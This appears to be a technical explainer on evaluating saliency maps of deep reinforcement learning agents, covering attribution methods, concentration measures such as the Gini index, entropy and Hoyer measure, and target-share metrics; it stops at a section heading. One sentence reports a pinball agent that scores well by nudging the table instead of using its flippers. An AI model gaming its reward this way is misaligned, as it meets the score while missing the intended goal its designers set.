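# Evaluating saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents

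## What a saliency map of a trained agent shows

A saliency map scores each feature of a model's input, often each pixel of an image, by how much it affects the model's output. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the image. They first made such maps for image classifiers. Since the mid-2010s they have also made them for deep reinforcement learning agents, neural networks that learn by trial and error to do tasks that take many steps, such as playing a game or moving a simulated robot.

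Saliency maps of trained agents often show a few bright spots on a dark screen. The hopeful interpretation is that training has taught the agent what matters and to ignore the rest. That interpretation depends on several assumptions, some of which concern the map more than the agent.

### A Pong agent and its two outputs

The Atari game Pong is a simple version of table tennis, with two paddles, a ball and a score display. A game runs to 21 points, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul et al., 2015) lists margins of −20.7 for random play, 14.6 for a human player and 21.0 for the paper's own agent.

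At each time step the agent receives the current screen (the state, $s$) and picks an action $a$: up, down or stay. It gets a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. Training pushes the agent towards actions that raise the return, the sum of future rewards

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes distant points count for less. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in a state. The value function $V(s)$ estimates the return from that state onwards. Two relatives of the value function come up often: $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent starts with action $a$, and the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better that action is than the agent's average choice.

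Many agents compute the policy and the value with one network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained such an agent on Pong for 40 million frames. Its network passes a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels through four convolutional layers and a recurrent layer that serves as memory, then outputs one number per action and one for the value. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. While the ball flew towards the agent, the policy's saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and nearly dark elsewhere, even on the ball. Once the agent had hit a shot that the opponent could not return, the bright area moved entirely to the ball.

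### How researchers compute the numbers

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that make saliency maps for agents. Fifteen use attention layers, ten perturb the input and seven use gradients.

The gradient is the simplest to write down. For an output $f$ and an input $x$, the saliency of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

which is how steeply the output moves when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. Wang and colleagues took $f$ to be the value in one map and the advantage of the best action in another. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, still work this way, with the gradients of $V$ and of $\log \pi$. One backward pass through the network covers every pixel, so the method is cheap. The maps tend to be noisy, though, and Greydanus and colleagues object that a step along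 the gradient usually leads to an image that the game could never produce. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Another, integrated gradients, adds them up along a straight path from a neutral baseline image to the real one.

Perturbation methods change part of the image by a visible amount and run the network again. Greydanus and colleagues blur one spot. If $I_t$ is the current frame, $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it and $M(i,j)$ a soft round mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

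$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the spot is half the squared change in the output:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_t) - \pi_u(I'_t) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_t) - V(I'_t)\big)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the raw action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Blurring every fifth pixel in each direction is enough. For an 80 by 80 frame, that takes 256 extra runs of the network per map. In Pong, the blur smears the ball, so the agent has less certain information about where the ball is.

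A blur can also add something. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated robot arms to reach a target and found that some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target. The map then lit up places that held nothing of interest. Their fix was to average many frames from the agent's episodes and to cover each spot with the matching patch of that average image, which is roughly what the network would expect to see there. Their score is the plain distance between the two outputs,

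$$S_{m,n} = \lVert F(x) - F(x^{occ}_{m,n}) \rVert_2$$

without the square. That looks like a detail, but it matters for anyone who wants to know how concentrated a map is. If covering the paddle moves the output three times as far as covering the ball, the paddle comes out three times as bright under this formula and nine times as bright under the squared one.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) points out a limitation of both methods. An agent may act because something is missing from the screen, and covering up what is there will not reveal that.

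Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel holds a share. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule: a unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $q_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ in the next layer, in the simplest case its activation times the connecting weight. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixel shares add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, put it, the method explains the output itself, while a gradient explains its local variation.

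Gradients and propagation rules can disagree about which pixels matter. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the gradients are 3 and 1, so the first pixel looks three times as important as the second. The simplest propagation rule gives the pixels shares of 0 and 2, so the first pixel looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because changing the first pixel would have a large effect on the output even though it contributes nothing to the present one.

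Attention layers are part of the agent, so nobody has to compute a map afterwards. In the design of Mott and colleagues, the network's memory sends out a query vector $q$, and every location in the processed image carries a key vector $k_{ij}$ and a value vector $v_{ij}$ (unrelated to the value function). The map and what the agent gets from it are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot k_{i'j'})}, \qquad \text{answer} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, v_{ij}$$

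The weights sum to 1, so more weight in one place means less elsewhere, and a location with a weight near zero passes almost nothing on. No method that works from outside the network guarantees this. The agent also outperformed a comparable network without attention or memory, with a median score across 57 Atari games of 407% of a human's, against 285%. But the weights apply to locations in the processed image, after convolutional and recurrent layers have mixed each location with its neighbours and with earlier frames. A bright patch therefore need not mean that the information came from the pixels underneath. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story".

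### Keeping only what bears on the chosen action

The scores described so far register any change in the output, whichever action it concerns. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show why this is a problem. In it, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the older methods mark it as salient because removing it makes every white move worse. They also mark a black pawn, because removing it would make a different bishop move attractive. Neither piece helps to explain the move that Stockfish chose.

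Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both effects. Let $\hat{a}$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the perturbed one. The first step turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much of its share $w$ the chosen action loses (the sum runs over all actions $b$):

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = w(s) - w(s')$$

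If the perturbation hurts all actions equally, as with the white queen, the shares stay put and $\Delta p$ is zero. The second step leaves $\hat{a}$ out, computes shares among the remaining actions before and after, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between them, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. A large divergence means that the feature mostly reshuffles the other actions. The last step combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is low when either part is low:

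$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent playing Pong has Q-values of 2 for up and 0 for both down and stay, so it moves up. The last column gives the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action, which is the score used in an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues (2018).

| Blurred feature | Effect on the Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA | Drop in Q |
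|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | all three fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball | up falls from 2 to 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Opponent's paddle | down rises from 0 to 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

SARFA removes the score display completely but hardly dims the opponent's paddle, the counterpart of the black pawn, because the game has so few actions. With two alternatives that start out equal, $D_{KL}$ cannot exceed $\ln 2$, so $K$ never drops below 0.59. With thirty alternatives, as in chess, it can drop to about 0.23. The filter for irrelevant features is therefore much stronger in chess than in Atari games with few actions, such as Pong and Breakout. In Atari games that use all 18 joystick actions, the minimum is about 0.26, close to that of chess. The shares also depend on the scale of the rewards. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of only 0.04 between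 the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, and with a gap that small the formula gives the two almost equal shares.

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by giving fifteen chess puzzles to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from the blur method's formula and 25% with maps from the method of Iyer and colleagues. The Iyer maps highlighted only a few pieces, yet they lowered the solve rate more than the blur method's maps, which highlighted many. A map that highlights few pieces is therefore not necessarily useful. Every map explained moves by the same program, so the differences in how many pieces they highlighted came entirely from the formula.

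### How agents differ from image classifiers

A classifier's saliency map usually concerns the class it picked, but an agent's two outputs can have quite different maps for the same frame. Wang and colleagues show this for Enduro, a racing game. The value map covers the score and the road up to the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map is almost dark while the road is clear, since steering left or right then makes little difference, and becomes bright when a car is directly ahead. Trumpp and colleagues found a similar split in Starpilot, a shooting game. The value maps spread over much of the scene, while the policy maps of their better network were concentrated around the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. They consider the broad value maps expected, because $V$ sums up the whole situation. A broad value map is therefore not evidence of a flaw in the agent, and comparing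 one agent's policy map with another's value map would be meaningless.

A game frame also has no correct label to check an agent's action against. With an image of a horse, someone can check a classifier's answer against the label "horse" and check the saliency map, at least roughly, against the horse's outline. In a given Pong frame, several actions may be equally good, and nobody can tell from the screen which pixels a good player should use.

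The agent must remember earlier frames to know which way the ball is moving, because a single frame shows only the ball's position. The blur method alters only the current frame. Greydanus and colleagues tried a rough test of memory by shrinking the contents of the recurrent layer by 1%. In Pong and Breakout (a game in which the ball knocks bricks out of a wall), this had the most effect just before the ball met the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

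Finally, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) stress in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the effects of these actions can interact over long periods, whereas a classifier only maps an image to a label. People therefore use agents' maps to make claims about behaviour over many frames, which are broader than claims about a single image. Agents are also harder to compare, because two agents that play differently see different screens, so maps from their own games reflect differences in both the networks and the screens. Beylier and colleagues avoid this problem by computing every map on the same 50 stored inputs.

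### Good at what, and what to ask of the map

"Good behaviour" can mean at least four things, and agents that pass on one often fail on another. The most common meaning is high reward in training. A second is success on unseen levels. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, the agents of Trumpp and colleagues reached about 0.9 out of 1 on the 200 levels they had trained on, while the best average on new levels was 0.67. A third is robustness to disturbance. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout, agents trained with one algorithm lost nearly all their reward, while agents with similar scores from two other algorithms lost almost none. The fourth is pursuit of the intended goal. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a pinball agent with an excellent score and a tightly focused saliency map that never used the flippers and won by nudging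 the table.

We can ask whether a saliency map is concentrated, whether it is faithful, and whether it explains why the agent acts as it does. A map is concentrated if a few features hold most of the total saliency, which can be calculated once the method and the output are fixed. It is faithful if changing the bright features changes the agent's output and changing the dark ones does not. The Pong map from the start of this section is clearly concentrated. Suppose it is also faithful, so that blurring the ball in the current frame leaves the policy almost unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits the fixed, predictable course of the game and has overfitted to its one opponent. But an agent whose memory already held the ball's direction and speed would also have little need of the ball in the current frame, and it might play well against any opponent. Distinguishing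 between these explanations requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the agent's behaviour shifts as predicted, such as swapping the opponent or deflecting the ball in mid-flight.

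## Measuring how concentrated a saliency map is

The Pong map of Greydanus and colleagues is visibly concentrated, but comparing how concentrated two agents' maps are, or checking whether one agent's map narrows during training, requires a numerical measure. Researchers use at least five such measures. These can rank the same two maps in opposite orders, mainly because they give different weight to the faint saliency that covers most of a typical map.

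All five measures start from the same list of saliencies. Let a map have $N$ features with non-negative saliencies $s_1, \dots, s_N$, and let $p_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$ be feature $i$'s share of the total.

### Five measures

The simplest is sparsity, the share of features whose saliency is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le \varepsilon\}}{N}$$

A feature just above the threshold counts as much as the brightest one in the frame, so the result depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold.

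The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally people share wealth. Sort the shares from smallest to largest and write $p_{(k)}$ for the one in place $k$. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the first of these two forms, and the second follows by rearranging:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(2k-N-1)\,p_{(k)}$$

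In the second form, each share gets a weight that depends only on its rank, from close to −1 for the faintest feature to close to +1 for the brightest. If all shares are equal, the weights cancel and $G$ is 0. If one feature holds all the saliency, $G$ is $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.9 for ten features and 0.9998 for the 6,400 pixels of an 80 by 80 frame. The Gini index can also be seen on a plot of the cumulative fraction of saliency against the cumulative fraction of features, added from faintest to brightest. Equal shares give a straight diagonal, and any other map gives a curve below it. The index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

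Saliency entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

A lower entropy $H$ means a more concentrated saliency map. $H$ is 0 if one feature has all the saliency and $\ln N$ if all $N$ features have equal shares. It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally bright features that would have the same entropy.

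The Hoyer measure compares the plain sum of the scores with the root of the sum of their squares:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \dfrac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

Hoyer's sparsity measure runs from 0 when all features have equal scores to 1 when only one feature has a nonzero score. The fraction in its numerator, the L1 norm of the scores divided by their L2 norm, is the square root of $n_2 = 1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total absolute score. If $k$ features are equally bright and the rest are zero, $n_2$ equals $k$.

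Effective complexity is different because nobody can compute it from the map alone. Nguyen and Martínez (2020) proposed it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that suffice to fix the output, so that varying all the others hardly matters. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, use a version of it for networks that read scanned documents. They blank out features one group after another, faintest first, and run the network each time until the output has moved too far from its original value $f(x)$:

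$$\frac{\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)^2}{f(x)^2} > \varepsilon_v$$

If the procedure ends at step $k^*$, the effective complexity is $(N - k^*)/N$, and low values mean that the output depends on only a few features. Two networks with identical maps can therefore score differently. If a network depends on a feature that its map shows as faint, blanking out that feature ends the procedure early and the score is high. The measure thus reflects both concentration and faithfulness, which is useful but makes it a poor test of concentration alone. Agents pose another problem because the denominator can be close to zero. In Pong, the value function is near zero whenever the agent expects to win and lose points equally often, and almost any change then exceeds the threshold.

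### Four maps of ten cells

A small example shows how the four measures computed from the map alone behave. Each map in the example has ten cells whose saliency values add up to 1.

| Map | Cells | Gini | Entropy (nats) | Hoyer | Share below a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 0.91, nine of 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| B | five of 0.2, five of 0 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
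| C | ten of 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| D | two of 0.35, eight of 0.0375 | 0.50 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0 |

Map A is the most concentrated by every measure, and no map is less concentrated than C. The order of B and D depends on the measure. They tie on the Gini index, but B is more concentrated by entropy and D by the Hoyer measure.

Entropy and the Hoyer measure rank B and D differently because of D's eight faint cells. Together these cells hold 30% of the saliency, but they contribute 57% of the entropy and only 4% of the sum of squares used in the Hoyer measure. D is therefore equivalent to 5.6 equally bright cells by entropy and 3.9 by the Hoyer measure, while B is equivalent to exactly five by both.

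Whether map B or map D is more concentrated depends on which cells are compared, so a better formula would not settle the question. D is more concentrated at the top, since its two brightest cells hold 0.70 of the saliency, compared with 0.40 in B. B is more concentrated at the bottom, since its five faintest cells hold none of the saliency, compared with 0.19 in D. The top matters for judging whether an agent relies mainly on one or two objects, and the bottom for judging whether it has learned to disregard the background. People asking these two questions may well reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of agents.

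The sparsity values in the last column can change a lot with a small change in the threshold. A tenth of D's maximum is 0.035, and D's faint cells are just above that, at 0.0375. If the threshold were a ninth of the maximum, D's sparsity would rise from 0 to 0.8, above B's.

### What a measure of sparsity ought to do

Hurley and Rickard set out six criteria for a measure of sparsity and checked fifteen measures against them. They worked in signal processing, where engineers look for representations that concentrate most of a signal's energy in a few numbers. Four of the criteria come from Dalton's work on wealth inequality, and the names still refer to money. The table restates the criteria for saliency maps. Its verdicts on the threshold count, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index come from Hurley and Rickard. Its verdicts on entropy follow from the formula, with entropy divided by $\ln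 N$ and its sign reversed so that high means concentrated.

| Criterion | What it requires | Count below a fixed threshold | Entropy | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving saliency from a brighter feature to a fainter one, without swapping their order, lowers the score | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying every saliency by the same number leaves the score alone | no | yes | yes | yes |
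| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every saliency lowers the score | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Joining the map to an exact copy of itself leaves the score alone | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | Once a feature is bright enough, making it brighter still raises the score | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | Adding features with no saliency raises the score | yes | yes | yes | yes |

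The threshold count does badly because most changes to a map never move a feature across the threshold. It can even change in the wrong direction. For example, if two cells have values of 0.02 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.04, shifting 0.012 from the brighter cell to the fainter one makes them more equal, at 0.032 and 0.038. Both are now below the threshold, so the map looks sparser than before. Reporting a share instead of a count satisfies Cloning, and setting the threshold relative to the maximum satisfies Scaling, but neither change satisfies Robin Hood.

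The Gini index satisfies all six properties because of its rank weights. Scaling holds because the formula uses only each feature's share of the total saliency. A Robin Hood transfer lowers the score because it moves saliency from a feature with a higher weight to one with a lower weight. Rising Tide holds because the weights add up to zero, so adding a constant to every saliency does not change the weighted sum but increases the total it is divided by. Cloning holds because the curve that defines the index plots percentages of features, so a map joined to its copy has the same curve.

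The other two criteria, Bill Gates and Babies, follow from the others. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with the Robin Hood and Scaling properties also has the Bill Gates property. Taking the same fraction from every feature except the brightest and giving it to the brightest is the reverse of Robin Hood, so it raises the score. Multiplying all the features by the constant that returns the others to their old values leaves the score unchanged, by Scaling. Only the brightest feature has then grown, and the score is higher than at the start. If the measure also has the Cloning property, a similar argument shows that it has the Babies property.

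The Hoyer measure fails only on Cloning. For the list 0, 1, 3, 5 it gives 0.479, and for the same list written out twice it gives 0.370, while the Gini index is 0.472 both times. With $m$ copies of a map, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \sqrt{n_2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1/\sqrt{m}}$$

where $N$ and $n_2$ belong to the original. The 1 in the denominator has turned into $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the denominator grows and the score drops.

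Enlarging an image by repeating its pixels is a form of Cloning. Going from 80 by 80 to 160 by 160 makes four copies of every pixel. This lowers the Hoyer measure by only 0.6%, although on a coarse 7 by 7 grid the same step lowers it by 8%. Entropy changes more. If 100 pixels of the small frame are equally bright and the rest are dark, entropy divided by $\ln N$ is 0.53, and enlarging the frame raises it to 0.59. The Gini index stays at 0.984. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is open to argument in some applications, and that the Hoyer measure is as good as the Gini index on their criteria if the number of features is fixed. That number is usually fixed within one study of one game.

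Shannon entropy gets no credit in their table, but neither of their two versions is the formula in the fourth column above. One squares the scores first, and the other does not divide by the total.

Hurley and Rickard also ran two numerical tests. In the first, they drew longer and longer lists of numbers from the same random distribution. A good measure should approach a stable value as the lists grow, and only the Gini index, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis (which measures how peaked a set of values is) did this. In the second, they gradually raised the proportion of zeros in a list. Kurtosis barely changed until almost all the numbers were zero, so only the Gini index and the Hoyer measure did well on both tests.

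### From signals to explanations

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, introduced the Gini index to the evaluation of saliency maps. They argued that maps should be sparse for the sake of the people who read them. If a network turns down a loan, for example, the customer and the regulator want a simple reason, and a short answer is impossible if the map gives weak or irrelevant features noticeable scores. In the same year, Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed entropy for much the same purpose and called it complexity.

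The two scores soon became a standard pair. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) use them in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* to represent one category of evaluation, alongside categories such as faithfulness and robustness. Researchers in that literature usually hold the network fixed and compare saliency methods, so a high Gini index counts in favour of the method. Comparing agents requires holding the method fixed and varying the network. Chalasani and colleagues do this too, because they mainly want to know whether adversarial training makes a network's maps sparser. But preferring maps that people can read quickly is no reason to think the networks behind them are better.

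Hedström and colleagues also tested the scores themselves, on image classifiers. A reliable score should barely change when they add slight noise to the input or the network's weights, and should get worse when they add enough noise to change the predicted class. On the ImageNet photographs, the Gini index got 0.636 out of 1 for reliability and entropy got 0.562. Under slight noise, entropy always ranked three saliency methods in the same order, but its values shifted more detectably than any other score's in the comparison. Under heavy noise, its values changed clearly but usually not in the right direction. The disrupted map got the worse entropy score in only 23% of cases in one test and 12% in the other, compared with 65% and 40% for the Gini index.

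The 40% figure means that, in one of the two tests, a map made after heavy disruption was at least as concentrated as the original more often than not. Across all the datasets, the complexity category was the least reliable of the five, which Hedström and colleagues find unsurprising for such simple calculations. Their experiments cover only classifiers, but the results give little reason to expect a damaged network to produce a blurry map.

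Entropy also did poorly in another setting. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify the decade from a world map of temperatures and scored each saliency map against a map of random numbers. The real maps were barely better than the random ones on entropy, while the Gini index showed a clearer gap. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the natural variability of climate data, but part of the explanation may be how entropy is calculated. Their grid has 13,680 cells, so the maximum entropy is 9.52, and a map of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of about 9.33. A map with all its saliency spread evenly over a tenth of the grid, which most people would call concentrated, would still have an entropy of 7.22. On their scale, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, it would score 0.23. The same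 map would have a Gini index of 0.90, compared with 0.33 for the random map, and would score 0.85.

The entropies are close together because entropy uses a logarithm. Converting them to numbers of equally bright cells gives 1,368 and roughly 11,300, which makes the difference clearer. The Gini index has the opposite problem on large frames, because it compresses differences among highly concentrated maps. On an 80 by 80 frame, a map with 25 equally bright pixels scores 0.996 and one with 225 scores 0.965, a difference of 0.03 for a bright area nine times as large.

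In practice, the measures agree only moderately. Saifullah and colleagues scored 13 saliency methods on four models and eight sets of documents. The rank correlations among the Gini index, entropy and the share of features above a threshold were between about 0.54 and 0.66. Effective complexity was only very weakly correlated with the Gini index and entropy, and not at all with the threshold share. This is to be expected, since it is the only one of the four that requires running the network again. A finding about concentration based on one measure could easily disappear with another.

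### What stays the same when the pixels are shuffled

Hurley and Rickard assume that the order of the numbers should not matter, and every measure on their list has this property. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a saliency map therefore does not change its sparsity, Gini index, entropy or Hoyer measure. Only effective complexity would change, because the procedure for computing it would then blank out different parts of the frame.

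Suppose 25 pixels in a Pong frame are equally bright and the rest are dark. The bright pixels could lie on the ball, on the score display, or scattered across the black background. All three maps have a Gini index of 0.996 and an entropy of 3.22, so these scores don't measure whether the bright pixels form a compact patch or whether the patch is in the right place. Checking the location requires knowing where the objects are.

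Compactness, at least, can come from the map itself. Saifullah and colleagues compute the typical distance between the saliency and the word that a network is labelling, as the root of the average squared distance, with each location weighted by its share. Replacing the word with the centre of the saliency gives a measure of spread that works for any frame:

$$\text{Spread} = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i\,\lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2}, \qquad \bar z = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

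where $z_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. It would separate the ball from the dust. It would also penalise an agent for watching the ball and its own paddle at opposite ends of the screen, which is a sensible thing to do in Pong, so a large spread is no more a fault than a small one is a virtue.

The Gini index also doesn't depend on the total amount of saliency, because it satisfies the Scaling criterion. In Enduro, the advantage map of Wang and colleagues is almost dark while the road is clear. The faint saliency that remains still has a Gini index, which may be high or low for reasons unrelated to driving. Such a score describes very little, and an average over an episode may include hundreds of them.

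### How processing moves the score

Researchers process the map before measuring its concentration, often only to make a clearer picture. The next table shows how three common processing steps affect map D. None of these steps changes map B's Gini index of 0.50 or its entropy of 1.61, because the map's bright cells are all equal and its other cells are zero.

| Step | Gini index of D | Entropy of D (nats) |
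|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| Square every score | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Subtract the smallest score from all | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Cap all scores at 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.20 |

D can be much more or much less concentrated than B, depending on the step. These steps are all ordinary. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues includes the squaring. Subtracting the minimum is the first half of the usual way to stretch a map over a full colour scale, and it amounts to Rising Tide in reverse. Capping keeps one very bright pixel from making the rest of the picture look black. Dividing by the sum or the maximum, however, is harmless for every measure except a fixed threshold.

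Squaring also changes what counts as a high score. A large map of random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a Gini index of 0.33. If the random numbers instead come from a bell curve centred on zero, the index is 0.41 after taking absolute values and 0.64 after squaring. A reported index of 0.6 might therefore be well above chance for one saliency method and below it for another.

A saliency threshold needs a unit as well as a value. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, counts the features whose absolute score is at least 0.1. That can work for a sentence of a dozen words. But on an 80 by 80 frame whose saliency sums to 1, at most ten pixels can reach 0.1, so the share below the threshold is at least 0.998 for every possible map. The paper also uses "sparsity" for the share of features that reach the threshold, so a lower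 number in its tables means a sparser map.

In a perturbation method, the size of the blur mask sets a lower limit on the size of the bright area. If an agent depends on a single pixel and a square mask moves across the frame one pixel at a time, a mask 5 pixels wide touches that pixel at 25 positions, all of which light up. A mask 15 pixels wide lights up 225. The entropy rises from 3.22 to 5.42 and the Hoyer measure falls from 0.95 to 0.82, although the agent is the same.

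Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation can give a pixel a negative score, meaning that the pixel counted against the output. None of the formulas above accepts negative shares, so researchers have to choose between taking absolute values and keeping only the positive part. If they also sum pixels into patches, the order of the two steps matters. Suppose one patch contains scores of +0.5 and −0.5 and another contains +0.1 and +0.1. Taking absolute values before summing gives the first patch 83% of the saliency, but summing first gives it none, because its scores cancel. Saifullah and colleagues, who sum first, saw this happen in real maps, where a word's text counted for a prediction and its position on the page counted against it, so the total was close to zero.

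**Number of features.** Saifullah and colleagues group pixels into patches because methods that cover whole patches produce coarser maps, which look simpler than pixel-by-pixel gradients whatever the network does. The blur method raises a similar issue because a researcher can measure concentration on its 256 scores per frame or on the full-size picture. If each score fills a block of 25 pixels, both measurements give the same Gini index, but the entropy of the full-size picture is higher by $\ln 25$, or 3.22.

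Blank background is a more serious problem for comparisons between games. Adding features with zero saliency to a map of $N$ features, for a new total of $N'$, changes the Gini index to

$$G' = 1 - \frac{N}{N'}(1 - G)$$

Surrounding map D with 90 blank cells raises its index from 0.50 to 0.95. The Babies criterion requires this increase, which is reasonable if the agent could have used those cells and did not. But if the cells are an empty black border, the increase reflects only the game's graphics. An agent playing Pong, where the screen is mostly empty, may well score higher than an equally selective agent in a crowded game.

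A study of many frames can score each frame and average the scores, or average the maps and score the result. Suppose the saliency follows a ball through ten frames of ten cells, with all of it in a different cell each time. Every frame has a Gini index of 0.9, and so does the average of the scores, but the average of the maps is map C, which has an index of 0. If all the saliency stayed in one cell of a fixed score display, both methods would give 0.9. Averaging the maps first therefore lowers the scores of agents that track moving objects. For maps with equal totals, the average map is never more concentrated than the frames are on average. If the totals differ, the brightest frames dominate the average map unless the researcher rescales each frame first, which gives nearly dark frames the same weight as bright ones.

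### What to report

A Gini index of 0.8 could come from map D after its minimum is subtracted, from a map with a single bright cell in five, or from a mediocre map with a wide black border. To make their scores comparable with others, authors need to report the saliency method, the output it explains, and whether its formula squares the change. They also need to report the mask or blur width, the treatment of negative scores, and any rescaling, clipping or smoothing, in the order applied. The report should include the number of features, any borders, enlargement or grouping, the set of frames, and whether averaging came before or after scoring. Authors also need to give the unit of any threshold and say, for each score, whether higher values mean a more or less concentrated map.

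Two additions would take little work. One is a second measure with a different weighting, such as entropy alongside the Hoyer measure. A difference between agents that appears on both measures is less likely to come from the faint part of the map alone. The other is the random baseline that Bommer and colleagues use, squared, clipped and averaged in the same way as the real maps. Publishing the raw scores for each frame would be even better, because other researchers could then recompute the number with their own choices and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

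## Measuring whether the highlights fall on what matters

A saliency map can be concentrated but off target, as a Pong map would be if all its bright pixels fell on the score display. The Enduro value map of Wang and colleagues is broad but on target, since it covers the whole road and a driver needs to see the road. To tell such cases apart, researchers need a reference that specifies which parts of the frame matter and is chosen independently of the map.

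Researchers have compared saliency maps with three kinds of reference. The first is a set of labelled objects, such as the ball, paddle and bricks, and the researcher adds up the saliency on each. The second is a task mask, which marks every pixel as relevant or irrelevant. The third is human gaze, recorded while people play the same game, which gives each pixel a degree of relevance without anyone having to draw outlines.

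### Target share and centre distance

With a mask, the simplest measure is the target share. Let $p_i$ again be pixel $i$'s share of the total saliency, $z_i$ its position, $\Omega$ the set of pixels in the target region and $c_\Omega$ the centre of that region. Then

$$\text{Target share} = \sum_{i \in \Omega} p_i, \qquad \text{Centre distance} = \Big\lVert \sum_i p_i z_i - c_\Omega \Big\rVert_2$$

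The target share runs from 0 to 1, but a good value depends on the size of the target. A share of 0.03 is three times what an even map would give if the target covers 1% of the frame, but the same as an even map would give if the target covers 3%. Dividing the target share by the fraction of the frame the target covers corrects for this.

Centre distance, the distance from the saliency's centre of mass to the target, can be more misleading. Two equally bright spots, ten pixels to the left and right of the target, give a perfect centre distance of 0 even though their target share is 0. An even map has its centre of mass in the middle of the frame, so its centre distance depends only on where the target is.

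### Four agents and one frame

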